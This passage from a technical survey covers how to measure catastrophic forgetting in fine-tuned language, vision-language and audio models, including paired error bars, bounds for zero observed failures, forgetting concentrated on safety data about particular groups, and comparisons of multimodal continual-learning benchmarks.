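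In the 2026 version of their paper, Harmon and colleagues class forgetting below 10% as low, 10–20% as moderate and above 20% as high. Most of the models had low or moderate forgetting on this scale, and the researchers conclude that training in sequence does not always cause catastrophic forgetting. But public models are a selected sample, since developers are unlikely to release a model whose training went badly. The labels can also sound milder than the numbers, since "low" forgetting of 8% means 80 lost answers in every 1,000 questions.

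Larger models generally forgot less after instruction training. Size made no consistent difference after further pretraining on code, where forgetting was 6.8%, 7.6%, 8.0% and 6.4% from the smallest model to the largest. Models trained on small reasoning datasets forgot little, but those trained on large ones forgot between 1.3% (INTELLECT-2, which the researchers suspect had barely changed) and 28.8% (OpenMath2).

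Some of the largest losses may come from answers in the wrong format rather than lost knowledge. The researchers read individual answers and found that models trained on code sometimes gave a number when the test asked for a letter, or put the answer inside a Python program. Qwen2.5-Coder seemed to have forgotten a lot with chat-style prompts, but much less with prompts that included worked examples. Their 2026 version uses a judge model, a language model that marks the answers, to address this. A developer who marks answers automatically should check a sample of the losses by hand.

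Harmon and colleagues also tried to undo forgetting by averaging a model's weights from before and after an update. When they averaged Qwen2.5-Instruct with OpenThinker, a reasoning model trained from it, forgetting stayed between 3.6% and 8.7%. When they averaged it with OpenThinker3, forgetting rose to between 26.0% and 33.5%, and the averaged model often repeated words without giving an answer.

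Their "safety" category consists of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as moral disputes, business ethics and truthfulness, so a low forgetting score in it does not show that a model still refuses harmful requests.

### Error bars for the net change

Test questions are a sample of all the questions a developer could have asked, and a different sample would have given a different result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a paired analysis when two models answer the same questions. The developer takes the difference in marks on each question, which is −1 for a loss, +1 for a gain and 0 for no change. The standard error, which measures how much the average difference would typically vary from sample to sample, is the standard deviation of these differences divided by the square root of the number of questions. With L losses and G gains among n questions, this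 is very nearly

SE = √[((L + G)/n − ((G − L)/n)²)/n]

With 50 losses and 40 gains in 1,000 questions, the observed change is −1.0 points and its standard error is √[(0.09 − 0.0001)/1,000], or 0.95 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from about −2.9 to +0.9 points, so the data are consistent with no fall as well as with a fall of almost 3 points.

A reader who has only the two totals, 70% and 69%, has to treat them as if they came from separate sets of questions. Each total then has a standard error of about 1.45 points, and the interval for the change widens to between −5.0 and +3.0 points. Pairing the results by question narrows the interval because both models tend to get the same questions wrong. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) describes this as a way to gain statistical power without new test data.

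A model may have forgotten something even if the interval includes zero. To claim that an update lowered the score by less than 2 points, a developer should choose that limit in advance and check that the whole interval lies above −2. The example fails this check. With the same rate of turnover, a developer would need about 7,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true fall of 1 point.

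These formulas assume that the questions are independent, but often they aren't. Reading tests ask several questions about one passage, and vision tests may ask several about one image. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which treat each passage or image as the unit sampled. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, found that the standard errors reported in typical language model evaluations were 40–60% too small.

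Having the model answer each question several times also reduces noise. In Miller's example, where question difficulty is spread evenly, asking twice cuts the variance by a third and asking four times cuts it by half. He advises against making the model's sampling less random just to get steadier scores, because that changes the behaviour being tested.

### What zero failures can show

The usual standard error for a single percentage, √[p(1 − p)/n], is misleading when a test finds no failures. If a model gives no harmful answers to 240 harmful prompts, the formula gives zero, as if the result were certain.

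A better approach is to calculate how high the true rate of harmful answers could plausibly be when a test finds none. If the model complies with a share p of harmful requests, the chance of seeing no harmful answer in n independent prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound at 95% confidence, which is close to 3/n for small p. For 240 prompts, the bound is about 1.25%, or one harmful answer in every 80 requests. A model that receives 100,000 such requests could give up to about 1,250 harmful answers. To lower the bound to 0.1%, a developer would need about 3,000 prompts with no failures.

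The same limit applies to comparisons. If neither the starting model nor the updated model fails any of the 240 prompts, the measured change is zero, but the true failure rate could still have risen from almost nothing to 1%, because a model with a 1% failure rate would pass all 240 prompts about 9% of the time.

The bound also assumes that the prompts are independent and resemble the requests the model will receive. If the 240 prompts are 24 requests in ten wordings each, and the model either succeeds on all ten wordings of a request or fails on all ten, the bound is about 12%.

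### Differences between training runs

Error bars over test questions apply to one trained model and don't include the variation between training runs. Repeating the same training with a different random seed can produce a different model, because the seed determines things like the order of the examples and the initial values of the LoRA weights. Researchers who claim that a method causes little forgetting need to account for this variation, but developers can ignore it when checking whether a particular released model forgot something.

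Researchers often use three seeds, which leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose three runs give net changes of −0.2, −1.0 and −1.8 points. The mean is −1.0 and the standard deviation is 0.8. The 95% interval for the mean runs from −3.0 to +1.0. It extends 4.3 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96 because three values give such a poor estimate of the spread. Ten runs with the same mean and spread would narrow the interval to between −1.6 and −0.4. The spread is even less certain than the mean, since with three runs the true standard deviation could plausibly be half the measured one or six times as large.

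Three seeds are also too few to rule out occasional bad runs. If none of the three runs shows a serious loss, the calculation used for the 240 prompts implies, at 95% confidence, that up to 63% of runs could still have one.

Harmon and colleagues report standard deviations with their results, such as 13.3 ± 4.6 for the culture category in OpenThinker-7B. Because they tested finished public models, these deviations reflect variation between rounds of testing, not between rounds of training.

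### Losses concentrated in one group

An average over a whole test can also hide a loss that falls mostly on one part of it. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, looked for such losses in safety data about different groups of people. They define biased forgetting for a group as

forgetting on questions about that group − forgetting on the whole task

and usually report the value for the worst-affected group.

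The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a text model without chat training, on two tasks in turn, one for capability and one for safety. The capability task was school science questions (ARC), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) or yes/no common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA 2.0). The safety task was ToxiGen, BBQ or SaFeRDialogues. In ToxiGen, the model labels statements about 13 groups as toxic or not. In BBQ, it answers questions designed to expose social bias in nine categories, such as age and religion. In SaFeRDialogues, it replies to someone who has objected to an unsafe remark, and a classifier checks the reply for toxicity. The researchers used 2,261 examples per task, trained every pair of tasks in both orders, and averaged the results over three seeds.

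In all nine pairs, the model forgot more of the first task when that was the safety task than when it was the capability task. The average loss was 17.9 points for safety tasks and 3.8 for capability tasks. The safety loss ranged from 0.8 points when CommonsenseQA followed SaFeRDialogues to 46.9 when it followed BBQ. After training on ToxiGen and then on CommonsenseQA 2.0, the model labelled only 53% of the ToxiGen statements correctly, where guessing would get about 50%.

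The losses were also uneven between groups. When science questions followed ToxiGen, ToxiGen accuracy fell by 6.9 points overall but by about 14 points on statements about Muslims. The largest gap between a group's loss and the average was 10.1 points, also for statements about Muslims, after CommonsenseQA 2.0, when the average loss was 38 points. Accuracy fell most on statements about Muslims after each of the three capability tasks, and Jewish and Native American people were always among the five groups with the largest losses. On BBQ the gaps were smaller, between 2.1 and 4.5 points, and age and disability were always among the four categories that lost most.

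Some of these gaps could be due to chance. With 100 test questions per group and 15% of the answers changing, noise alone would typically put the worst of the 13 groups about 6 points above the average. The similar ranking after different capability tasks makes pure chance less likely, but it is weaker evidence than three separate experiments would be, because the researchers started the second task from the best model from the first.

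Ung and colleagues suggest that safety tasks are easier to forget because training on them ends in a sharper minimum, a narrow valley in the loss where a small change to the weights raises the loss steeply. If training has settled at a minimum, the increase in the old loss is at most roughly

½ · (steepest curvature) · (distance the weights move)²

Training on ToxiGen and BBQ ended in sharper minima than training on the capability tasks, but training on SaFeRDialogues, which the model forgot least, did not. Across the six tasks, curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting. Six tasks are too few to separate curvature from other differences, such as the format of the answers. The distance term fits the finding that a higher learning rate on the second task caused more forgetting.

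In their setting, a third round of training on a random 5% of the safety data, about 113 examples, restored accuracy on the safety task almost to its original level, with little loss on the capability task.

The results cover only one 7-billion-parameter text model, sequences of two tasks before the repair, and the groups included in the datasets. The researchers chose a model without chat training so that refusals would not interfere with their measurements. The experiment therefore measured how well the model recognised toxicity and avoided bias, but not whether it kept refusing harmful requests.

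## Measuring forgetting in vision-language models

Since 2023, researchers have built several tests of forgetting for models that take images and text. The tests differ in which weights change during training, which tasks the model learns and what counts as a correct answer. None of those described here includes harmful requests, so none can show whether a model still refuses them.

### The model as an image classifier

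The earliest of these tests, EMT ("Evaluating MulTimodality"), treats the whole model as an image classifier. In *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) showed each model a picture with a list of class names and told it to answer with one of them. GPT-3.5 judged the answers. The pictures came from four standard datasets: handwritten digits (MNIST) and three sets of colour photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and miniImagenet).

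The first test compared four public models with the vision encoders inside them, which can classify pictures without a language model. Nearly all the models did worse than their encoders. This is weak evidence of forgetting, because an encoder is not an earlier version of the whole model. The encoder also has an easier task, since it only has to pick the class name that fits best. The full model writes free text and can fail by listing eight class names, or by answering "a picture of a fish in a tank" when the label is "aquarium fish".

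The second experiment had a proper starting model, LLaVA, which was fine-tuned on one of four datasets for three passes and tested on the other three. Training only the projector on a set of colour photographs improved results on the other photograph datasets after one pass, but the model began to overfit in the second and third. Training LoRA weights in the backbone as well made scores on the other datasets fall sharply after a single pass. A model trained on the digits answered "The airplane is 8" when asked to classify a photograph of an airplane. The encoder stayed frozen throughout, so the damage must have come from changes to the projector and the backbone.

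EMT covers only classification, and its marking is uncertain. Zhai and colleagues note that it is unclear whether "dog" is a correct answer for an African hunting dog. They suggest that similar tests could in future measure bias towards unsafe outputs.

### Sequences of tasks and the effect of similarity

He et al. studied sequences of captioning and question-answering tasks rather than single datasets. They froze the encoder and the language model and trained the part that connects them. When they trained BLIP2 on two captioning tasks and then three question-answering tasks, its scores on the earlier tasks ended an average of 49.2 points below their previous best. The final model did worse on those tasks than BLIP2 had before any of this training.

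InstructBLIP forgot less than BLIP2, both when the researchers trained the two models on partly different task sequences and when they trained them on the same four tasks. Average forgetting on those four tasks was 41.9 points starting from BLIP2 and 23.9 starting from InstructBLIP, so the starting model matters. Most of the difference in final scores was in captioning, where the model that started from InstructBLIP scored 79.9 and the one that started from BLIP2 scored 33.4. On VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their photographs, the two scored within 0.2 points of each other.

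To study task similarity, He and colleagues trained a model on one task and then another, for every pair of tasks in their set. When both tasks were of the same kind, such as two captioning tasks or two question-answering tasks, the model usually forgot less, and what it learned on one carried over better to the other.

Similar tasks still interfere with each other. VQA v2 and GQA both consist of questions about photographs. A projector trained on VQA v2 scored 47.3 on GQA, not far below the 53.2 of a projector trained on GQA. Further training on GQA raised the first projector's GQA score to 52.8 but lowered its VQA v2 score from 66.0 to 59.9.

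The researchers also used task similarity to reduce forgetting. They represented each task by its average image, instruction and answer vectors, and compared these between tasks. They then adapted elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks, by relaxing the penalty where an old task resembled the new one. This cut forgetting from 25.8 to 23.2 points in the sequence that started from BLIP2. Replaying 1% of the old examples helped much more, cutting forgetting to 4.8 points.

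Some of the losses in these experiments were changes of style. After training on a captioning task that involves reading text in pictures, a model described writing on objects that had none. After training on VQA v2, whose reference answers are short, it gave short captions that were still roughly correct.

### Scoring the form of an answer separately from its content

In *CoIN*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tried to separate such changes in answer format from lost knowledge. They trained LoRA weights in three models on eight tasks in turn, including answering science questions, naming objects, locating objects in pictures and reading book covers. They then scored every answer twice. For the first score, an answer is correct only if it matches the reference in the required format. For the second, a judge model (Qwen-1.5-32B) grades only the content.

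The science questions, which ask for the letter of the right option, show the difference. After the last task, LLaVA answered one of them with "New Hampshire" where the reference was "B", which gets zero for form but full marks for content. Across all the science questions, its score for exact answers fell from 82 to 21, while its content score fell only from 92 to 82.

| Model | Backward transfer, exact answers | Backward transfer, content |
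|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | −32.6 | −10.9 |
| Qwen-VL | −16.9 | −3.3 |
| MiniGPT-v2 | +6.0 | 0.0 |

Chen, Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models mainly lost the ability to follow the instructions and kept most of the knowledge. LLaVA's scores before and after the sequence support this. Its average for exact answers over the eight tasks rose from 7.1 to 28.7, so the sequence taught it a good deal about the form of the answers. Its average for content fell only from 65.3 to 62.8.

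The content score also has weaknesses. The judge gave 8 out of 10 to "Car" for a picture of a pickup, so it can miss a loss of fine detail. GPT-4 and human raters agreed with it on the overall trend, with backward transfer of −11.5 and −8.1 for LLaVA, but not on every task. On VizWiz, scores rose by 5 points under the Qwen judge but fell by 17 under GPT-4. The content losses were also uneven across tasks, with almost half of LLaVA's net loss coming from naming objects in ImageNet photographs, where its score fell from 97 to 55. More lenient scoring alone cannot show whether a model that stops giving a correct answer has lost the underlying knowledge, so other experiments are needed.

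The researchers varied the training data in two ways. With a tenth of the data, LLaVA's backward transfer on exact answers improved from −32.6 to −16.2, and its average final score in this sequence was 30.9, slightly higher than with all the data. When the researchers instead drew each instruction at random from ten wordings, the final score on the science questions rose from 21 to 55, but the score on VizWiz fell from 32 to 13, and backward transfer hardly changed.

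### Grading the reasoning as well as the answer

Guo and colleagues designed MLLM-CTBench for models that reason before they answer. It has about 70,000 examples from 16 public datasets, in seven tasks. GPT-4 wrote a worked solution for each training example. In the mathematics, economics and science tasks, the final answer usually has to match the reference exactly. The medicine, art and text-reading tasks use ROUGE-L, which measures how much wording the answer and the reference share in the same order.

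A second model grades the reasoning from 0 to 100 on its logic, its use of the image and its subject knowledge. Guo and colleagues trained this grader on GPT-4's preferences between pairs of responses and checked it against human ratings on 630 examples. Its rank correlation with those ratings was 0.73 to 0.78, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 between human raters. The grader is good enough to show broad trends, but small differences between two models could come from errors in its grading.

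For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, backward transfer was −6.4 for answers and −3.7 for reasoning. On questions about art, the answer score fell from 32.4 to 14.0, while the reasoning score fell from 64.1 to 56.0. The two scores are hard to compare because the grading scheme for reasoning allows up to 25 points for an irrelevant response, which could explain some of the apparent stability in reasoning.

The paper reports a larger contrast for LLaVA-1.5-7B, −15.4 for answers and −6.5 for reasoning. But the −6.5 is probably a mistake, because its row in the table repeats the answer scores of a Qwen experiment. The results for methods designed to reduce forgetting are more useful. On both models, reasoning scores fell less than answer scores with most of these methods. One exception was the distillation method LwF, with which LLaVA lost 8.6 points on answers and 11.3 on reasoning.

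Guo and colleagues also used regression to find out which part of the reasoning score best explained the lost answers. Subject knowledge had the largest standardised coefficient, at 1.87, but the next part was close behind at 1.74. Coefficients above 1 usually mean that the explanatory scores are strongly correlated, which makes their ranking unreliable. The result seems to conflict with CoIN, where most of the loss was in the form of the answer. Both findings could be right, because the benchmarks differ in their tasks and the models in CoIN gave short answers without worked solutions.

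The benefit of each method depended on the model. Replay improved LLaVA's backward transfer from −15.4 to −1.8 and raised its average final score from 35.6 to 47.7. On Qwen2.5-VL-3B, replay halved forgetting, from −6.4 to −3.2, but left the average final score about the same. On the same model, supervised fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning on each task gave a higher average final score (59.7) than either method alone. Its backward transfer was −2.4, slightly worse than the −1.9 of reinforcement learning alone. The results table lists −1.2 for the combination, but we calculated −2.4 from the individual task changes.

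### Familiar and unfamiliar images and questions

Experiments so far suggest that a vision-language model usually loses much of its earlier ability when it is fine-tuned. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think* that much of this loss comes from training too aggressively. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on one task, choosing the right name for an ImageNet photograph from four options. To make the task harder, they drew the three wrong options from the names CLIP rated most similar to the picture.

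They then tested the model on four combinations of familiar or unfamiliar images with familiar or unfamiliar questions. A familiar image is an ordinary photograph like those in the training data, and a familiar question asks for the name of what it shows. The table gives accuracy before and after they trained the whole backbone with a learning rate of 0.000001. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.

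| | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar question | ImageNet: 80.1 → 91.4 | Flowers, cars and other objects: 86.8 → 87.9 |
| Unfamiliar question | ImageWikiQA (facts about the object shown): 53.4 → 43.0 | MMMU and VMCBench (general tests): 61.8 → 60.3 |

Accuracy held up in both cells with unfamiliar images. To see why, the researchers varied the learning rate and the weights they trained:

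| Weights trained | Learning rate | Final accuracy on the new task | Change with familiar question, unfamiliar images | Change with both unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole backbone | 0.00001 | 91.6 | −16.6 | −33.6 |
| Whole backbone | 0.000001 | 91.4 | +1.1 | −1.5 |
| LoRA in the backbone | 0.0001 | 91.1 | +0.5 | −3.0 |
| Vision encoder | 0.00001 | 91.1 | −9.9 | −2.8 |
| Vision encoder | 0.000001 | 91.0 | −1.4 | +0.5 |
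| Projector | 0.00001 | 89.7 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| Projector | 0.000001 | 86.9 | +0.3 | +0.1 |

(The paper labels the fourth column as unfamiliar questions about familiar images. Its value for the whole backbone at the low rate, +1.1, matches the result for unfamiliar images given elsewhere in the paper, so the label appears to be wrong.)

With the higher learning rate, the backbone's scores on the general tests fell by a third of the scale, and it gained only 0.2 points on the new task. The weights had moved much further than the task required. A lower rate limits how far they move, and LoRA or a frozen backbone limits which changes are possible. Either limit prevented most of the loss. Of these methods, only training the projector clearly lowered the score on the new task, by 1.9 to 4.7 points.

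The model could already name 80% of the pictures, so it may have had little to learn. The researchers repeated the experiment with microscope images of blood cells to address this. Accuracy rose from 18.2% to 84.3%, while the average on the general tests fell by only 0.6 points. The low rate also worked on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which lost nothing on the general tests, but LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 3.7 points, so the method does not prevent forgetting equally well in every model.

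Forgetting remained only in the cell with familiar images and unfamiliar questions. ImageWikiQA pairs ImageNet pictures with questions such as where an animal lives. Accuracy fell by 10.4 points even at the low learning rate. Li and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to name the object in any ImageNet picture, whatever the question. To check, they replaced one wrong option in each question with the object's name. Before fine-tuning, this lowered accuracy from 53.3% to 42.1%. After fine-tuning, it lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 5.6%, far below the 25% expected from guessing, because the model was picking the name and ignoring the question.

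The experiment shows a strong habit, but it doesn't prove that the habit caused all of the original 10.4-point loss, because the ordinary test doesn't usually offer the object's name as an option.

A low learning rate could not prevent the habit of answering with names, since every training example reinforced it, but replacing half of the examples with other data could. Questions about flowers helped little, because they also asked for names. Questions about text on book covers helped more, and a broad set of instructions (LLaVA-665K) helped most, while accuracy on the new task changed by no more than about 1 point. The added data did not need to include ImageNet pictures, and raising its share to 70% brought no further improvement.

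All four cells use multiple-choice questions, and the prompts specify a single-letter answer, so the design can't detect the loss of answer format that was the main kind of forgetting in CoIN. In a smaller experiment, the researchers trained on open-ended questions about pathology images, and accuracy fell from 48.4% to 45.0% on one part of MMMU and from 75.2% to 74.2% on VMCBench.

Li and colleagues then applied the low learning rate to a sequence of five subjects: satellite images, medicine, driving, science and finance. Without replay, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged about 67% across the five at the end of the sequence. The best specialised method in their comparison reached 51%, and ordinary LoRA reached 28%. The comparison is not fully controlled, because they took the other methods' scores from an earlier paper and changed one of the rules for marking the science answers. It also covers only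 the five trained subjects, so it doesn't show what happened to the model's general abilities over the sequence.

### Language ability after visual training

Adding vision to a text model is already a round of further training. *Improving Multimodal Large Language Models Using Continual Learning* (Srivastava et al., 2024) treats this step as a continual learning problem and reports that it lowers scores on language tasks.

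Later visual training can do the same. Two of the seven tasks in MLLM-CTBench, a set of mathematics problems and questions about monetary policy, contain no images. Guo and colleagues trained the mathematics task first and the economics task fourth. Most of the later tasks involved images. The table compares accuracy right after each task's own stage with accuracy at the end:

| Model | Mathematics in text | Economics in text |
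|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 79.8 → 52.2 | 67.1 → 29.8 |
| InternVL3-2B | 88.9 → 46.6 | 35.6 → 34.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 90.9 → 91.9 | 92.1 → 84.5 |

Visual training may not be the only cause of the loss, since the economics stage also came after mathematics and many of the science questions in the last stage have no image. But the results show that a model can lose much of its skill with text during a mostly visual training sequence, and that the loss varies greatly between models. A developer who tests only visual tasks would miss this loss. Replay nearly removed the loss in mathematics for LLaVA, which finished at 79.1.

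### When forgetting is negative

When a model does better on an old task at the end of a training sequence than right after learning it, its forgetting score for that task is negative. This can mean that training on later tasks helped with the old one, or that the model learned the old task badly the first time.

MiniGPT-v2's positive backward transfer in CoIN, +6.0, mostly reflects poor initial learning. Right after training on the science questions, the model scored only 28.8, below its starting score of 32.2, but it reached 44.4 by the end. Chen, Zhu and colleagues suggest that it received too little training at each stage. Its average final score was 26.2, lower than the 28.7 of LLaVA, which forgot the most of the three models.

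A large gain on one task can also hide losses on others. When Guo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B with EWC in the reverse order, the model scored 38.3 on economics after the economics stage, then rose 32.1 points to 70.4. The starting model had scored 78.2, so the gain was only a partial recovery from a bad stage. That one gain brought the method's backward transfer to −2.2, among the best in the comparison, even though the other five earlier tasks had lost 9.6 points on average.

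The satellite task in the five-subject sequence is a more encouraging example. With the low learning rate and no replay, accuracy was 77.1% after training on the task and 79.1% at the end of the sequence. Ordinary LoRA reached a slightly higher 80.7% at first but finished at 26.8%. The model trained at the low learning rate had learned nearly as much as it could have and then kept it, so its small later gain does not reflect poor initial learning.

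### Why scores from different benchmarks cannot be compared

In simple sequential training, average forgetting was 49.2 points for BLIP2 in the first sequence of He and colleagues, 32.6 for LLaVA in CoIN and 15.4 for LLaVA-1.5-7B in MLLM-CTBench. It would be wrong to conclude that BLIP2 forgets three times as much as LLaVA, or that the version of LLaVA in MLLM-CTBench is twice as robust as the one in CoIN. The tests measure different things:

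| Test | Weights trained | Earlier score used for comparison | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMT | Projector, with or without LoRA | Encoder alone, or model before fine-tuning | Judge model |
| He and colleagues | Connecting part | Best earlier score | Mixed, some scores above 100 |
| CoIN | LoRA | Score after own stage | Exact answers, and a judge for content |
| MLLM-CTBench | LoRA or all weights | Score after own stage | Exact answers and overlap of wording |
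| Li and colleagues, four cells | One part at a time | Starting model | Multiple choice |

Some of these differences are easy to correct. The CoIN and MLLM-CTBench figures are both the total loss divided by the number of all tasks. Dividing by the number of earlier tasks alone gives 37.3 points for CoIN and 17.9 for MLLM-CTBench.

The choice of tasks is harder to correct for, because it limits how much a model can lose. In CoIN, LLaVA scored 96 on ImageNet right after training on it and 10 at the end of the sequence, and this drop accounts for a third of its total loss. In simple sequential training on MLLM-CTBench, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 19.4 on reading text right after learning it, so it could lose at most 19.4 points there. A benchmark full of hard tasks will produce low forgetting scores even for a model that forgets nearly everything it learned. Captioning has the opposite effect, because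 its scores can exceed 100, which lets a single captioning task dominate the average.

Even results on benchmarks with the same name may not be comparable. The original CoIN has eight tasks, one of which combines three datasets for locating objects. *Attention-Spectrum Regularization for Replay-Free Continual Multimodal LLMs* (2026) describes CoIN as ten datasets, trains on them in ten stages and converts their different metrics to a common scale. A method's forgetting score on one version is therefore weak evidence of how it would do on the other.

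## Measuring forgetting in audio models and in models that gain modalities in turn

Word error rate, the usual measure of speech recognition, rises as the model gets worse and has no upper limit, so combining it with accuracies can produce a meaningless forgetting score. A similar problem arises with models that gain modalities in turn, because the tests for images, sound and video often use different scales.

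### Word error rate

To score a transcript, software lines it up with a correct one, called the reference, using as few edits as possible. The word error rate (WER) is

WER = (S + D + I)/N

where S is the number of words the model got wrong (substitutions), D the number it left out (deletions), I the number it added (insertions) and N the number of words in the reference. For a whole test set, researchers usually add up the errors in all recordings and divide by the total number of reference words.

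WER can exceed 100% because it counts inserted words, and a model can insert any number of them. Suppose a recording contains the question "who wrote Hamlet" and the model outputs "William Shakespeare wrote Hamlet around 1600". One substitution and three insertions against a three-word reference give a WER of 133%. The model recognised the speech but answered the question instead of transcribing it. A model that learns to answer spoken questions after learning speech recognition could start doing this, so a developer who sees WER jump should read some of the outputs before concluding that the model can no longer recognise speech.

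Small differences in WER can also be large in relative terms. Alibaba's Qwen3-Omni handles text, images, sound and video, and comes in an ordinary version and one that reasons before it answers. In *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report WERs on clean audiobook recordings of 1.22% for the ordinary version and 2.22% for the reasoning version. That difference of 1 percentage point means the reasoning version makes 82% more errors.

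### Combining error rates with accuracies

Suppose a model learns speech recognition, then spoken question answering, then a third task. The scores are invented:

| | After own stage | After last stage |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition (WER) | 5 | 25 |
| Spoken questions (accuracy) | 80 | 60 |
| Average of the two | 42.5 | 42.5 |

The average doesn't change even though the model has become much worse at both tasks, because the rise in one number cancels the fall in the other.

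Reversing the sign for WER fixes the cancellation and gives a loss of 20 points on each task. The two losses are still not equivalent, because the model makes five times as many errors as before in speech recognition but only twice as many on the questions.

To put the tasks on a common scale, the developer can calculate how much of what the model learned it has since lost:

(score after own stage − final score)/(score after own stage − starting score)

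The units and signs cancel, so the formula works for both error rates and accuracies. If the starting model had a WER of 100% and an accuracy of 20%, the fine-tuned model has lost 20/95 (21%) of what it learned in speech recognition and 20/60 (33%) of what it learned about spoken questions. These two fractions can be averaged, which gives 27%.

The formula becomes unstable when a model learned little, because the divisor is close to zero. It also doesn't work for abilities the starting model already had, since no stage taught them. For those, the developer can divide the drop in score by the starting score, after converting any WER to 100 − WER, which is negative when WER exceeds 100%. No conversion suits every case, so a report should also print the original scores for each task.

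### Recognisers and audio encoders

Forgetting was a problem in speech recognition before language models could process audio. *Using Adapters to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition* (2022) describes how recognisers forget when developers extend them to new languages, dialects or data without retraining on all the old data. In *Updating Only Encoders Prevents Catastrophic Forgetting of End-to-End ASR Models* (2022), Takashima, Horiguchi and colleagues adapted recognisers from audiobooks to recordings of meetings and found that updating only the encoder's linear layers prevented forgetting.

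An audio encoder can also forget when it learns to match sound with a new modality. In *Multi-Modal Continual Pre-Training for Audio Encoders*, Kim, Wu and colleagues trained an encoder to match sounds with images from video and then with written captions. They measured how often the right item was among its first ten search results. The table gives the results for finding images and captions from sounds, in two test sets.

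| Training on captions | Image from sound | Caption from sound |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder frozen, only a small added part trained | 66.4 | 10.9 |
| Encoder trained without protection | 33.5 | 42.9 |
| Encoder trained with distillation (Mod-X) | 43.8 | 46.8 |

Freezing the encoder preserved its ability to match sounds with images, but the model then learned captions poorly. Distillation did better on captions than unprotected training and recovered about a third of the performance lost on images.

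### Text ability after speech training

Hsiao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Mitigation Strategies for Catastrophic Forgetting in End-to-End Training*, measured how much of its ability with typed prompts a Llama 3.2 model with 11 billion parameters lost when they trained it on speech. They removed its vision encoder and added 10,000 speech tokens to its vocabulary, so that it could read and produce sound in the same way as text, and then trained it in three stages:

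1. transcribing speech, using 960 hours of audiobooks
2. reading text aloud, using the same recordings
3. answering spoken questions, by writing out the question and the answer and then speaking the answer.

They trained LoRA weights in the attention layers, as well as all the weights in the embedding layer, the output layer and the last five attention layers. The table shows the model's accuracy on typed prompts before and after the three stages. The last two rows come from IFEval, which checks whether a response follows instructions on matters such as length and format.

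| Typed test | Starting model | After training, no protection | After training, with replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-Questions | 70.0 | 14.3 | 66.3 |
| WebQuestions | 61.5 | 3.6 | 55.2 |
| Trivia QA | 78.9 | 6.0 | 66.4 |
| IFEval, all instructions in a prompt followed | 67.1 | 9.2 | 47.5 |
| IFEval, single instructions followed | 77.1 | 20.1 | 57.9 |

Without protection, the model lost most of its ability to answer typed questions. The largest drop came when it learned to read text aloud. Some of the loss may occur because a model that has just learned to read sentences aloud might repeat a question instead of answering it. Hsiao and colleagues don't separate this effect from lost knowledge, but they report that question answering recovered slightly in the third stage, when the model began writing text answers again.

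Replay prevented most of the damage with very little data. At each stage, the researchers added a random sample from each earlier dataset, each 0.5% of the size of the current one. Llama's original training data wasn't available, so they used text instructions and replies generated by a related model, Llama 3 8B. Even with replay, the model lost 20 points on following all the instructions in a prompt and an average of 7.5 points on the three question sets. A developer who tested only factual questions would have missed most of the remaining loss.

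Replay also helped with the new task, raising the model's accuracy at answering spoken questions in text from 7.3% to 50.3% on LLaMA-Questions. The model needs its old knowledge to answer new kinds of questions, so forgetting can also hold back learning.

Two other methods did little on their own. One averaged the model's weights from different stages, and the other slightly reduced the strength of the LoRA correction after training. Simple averaging combined with replay raised the score on typed LLaMA-Questions from 66.3 to 68.0, but cut the share of correct spoken replies to spoken questions from 28.7% to 16.7%.

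The study covers one model and one order of stages and includes no test of refusal. The researchers also don't report WER after the later stages, so the results don't show whether the model forgot speech recognition, the first task it learned.

### Zero forgetting by switching parts off

Some methods avoid forgetting across modalities by giving each modality its own weights. *LLMs Can Evolve Continually on Modality for X-Modal Reasoning* (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) presents PathWeave, which starts from a model that handles images and adds video, audio, depth maps and 3D shapes in turn. PathWeave freezes the encoders, the language model and the original projector, and trains small modules added to the projector for each new modality. These modules can draw on the frozen modules from earlier modalities.

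The forgetting rate after each stage is the average drop from each earlier dataset's best score, taken first within each modality and then across modalities. Ordinary fine-tuning had lost 65.3 points by the end of the sequence, while PathWeave lost 0.00 at every stage.

Forgetting is zero by design, because when Yu and colleagues test an old modality, they remove the modules added for later ones, which restores the earlier model. Like the separate networks for rotated digits, it can't forget, so the relevant question is how much it learned. Another method in their comparison, EProj, also had zero forgetting, but its average audio score right after audio training was 17.7, compared with 56.6 for PathWeave and 61.0 for ordinary fine-tuning.

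A zero forgetting rate also doesn't show how the model handles inputs that combine modalities, such as a picture with a spoken question. Such inputs may need several sets of modules at once, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't learn joint reasoning across modalities step by step. In *Merge then Realign*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the later modules stay in place. They built a version of PathWeave for a different model, with the modules in the language model instead of the projector. After training on video, audio and 3D shapes, its image-captioning score had fallen from 100.8 to 66.9. Because the design differs, this is an imperfect test of the original method, but it shows how much a zero forgetting rate can depend on the testing procedure.

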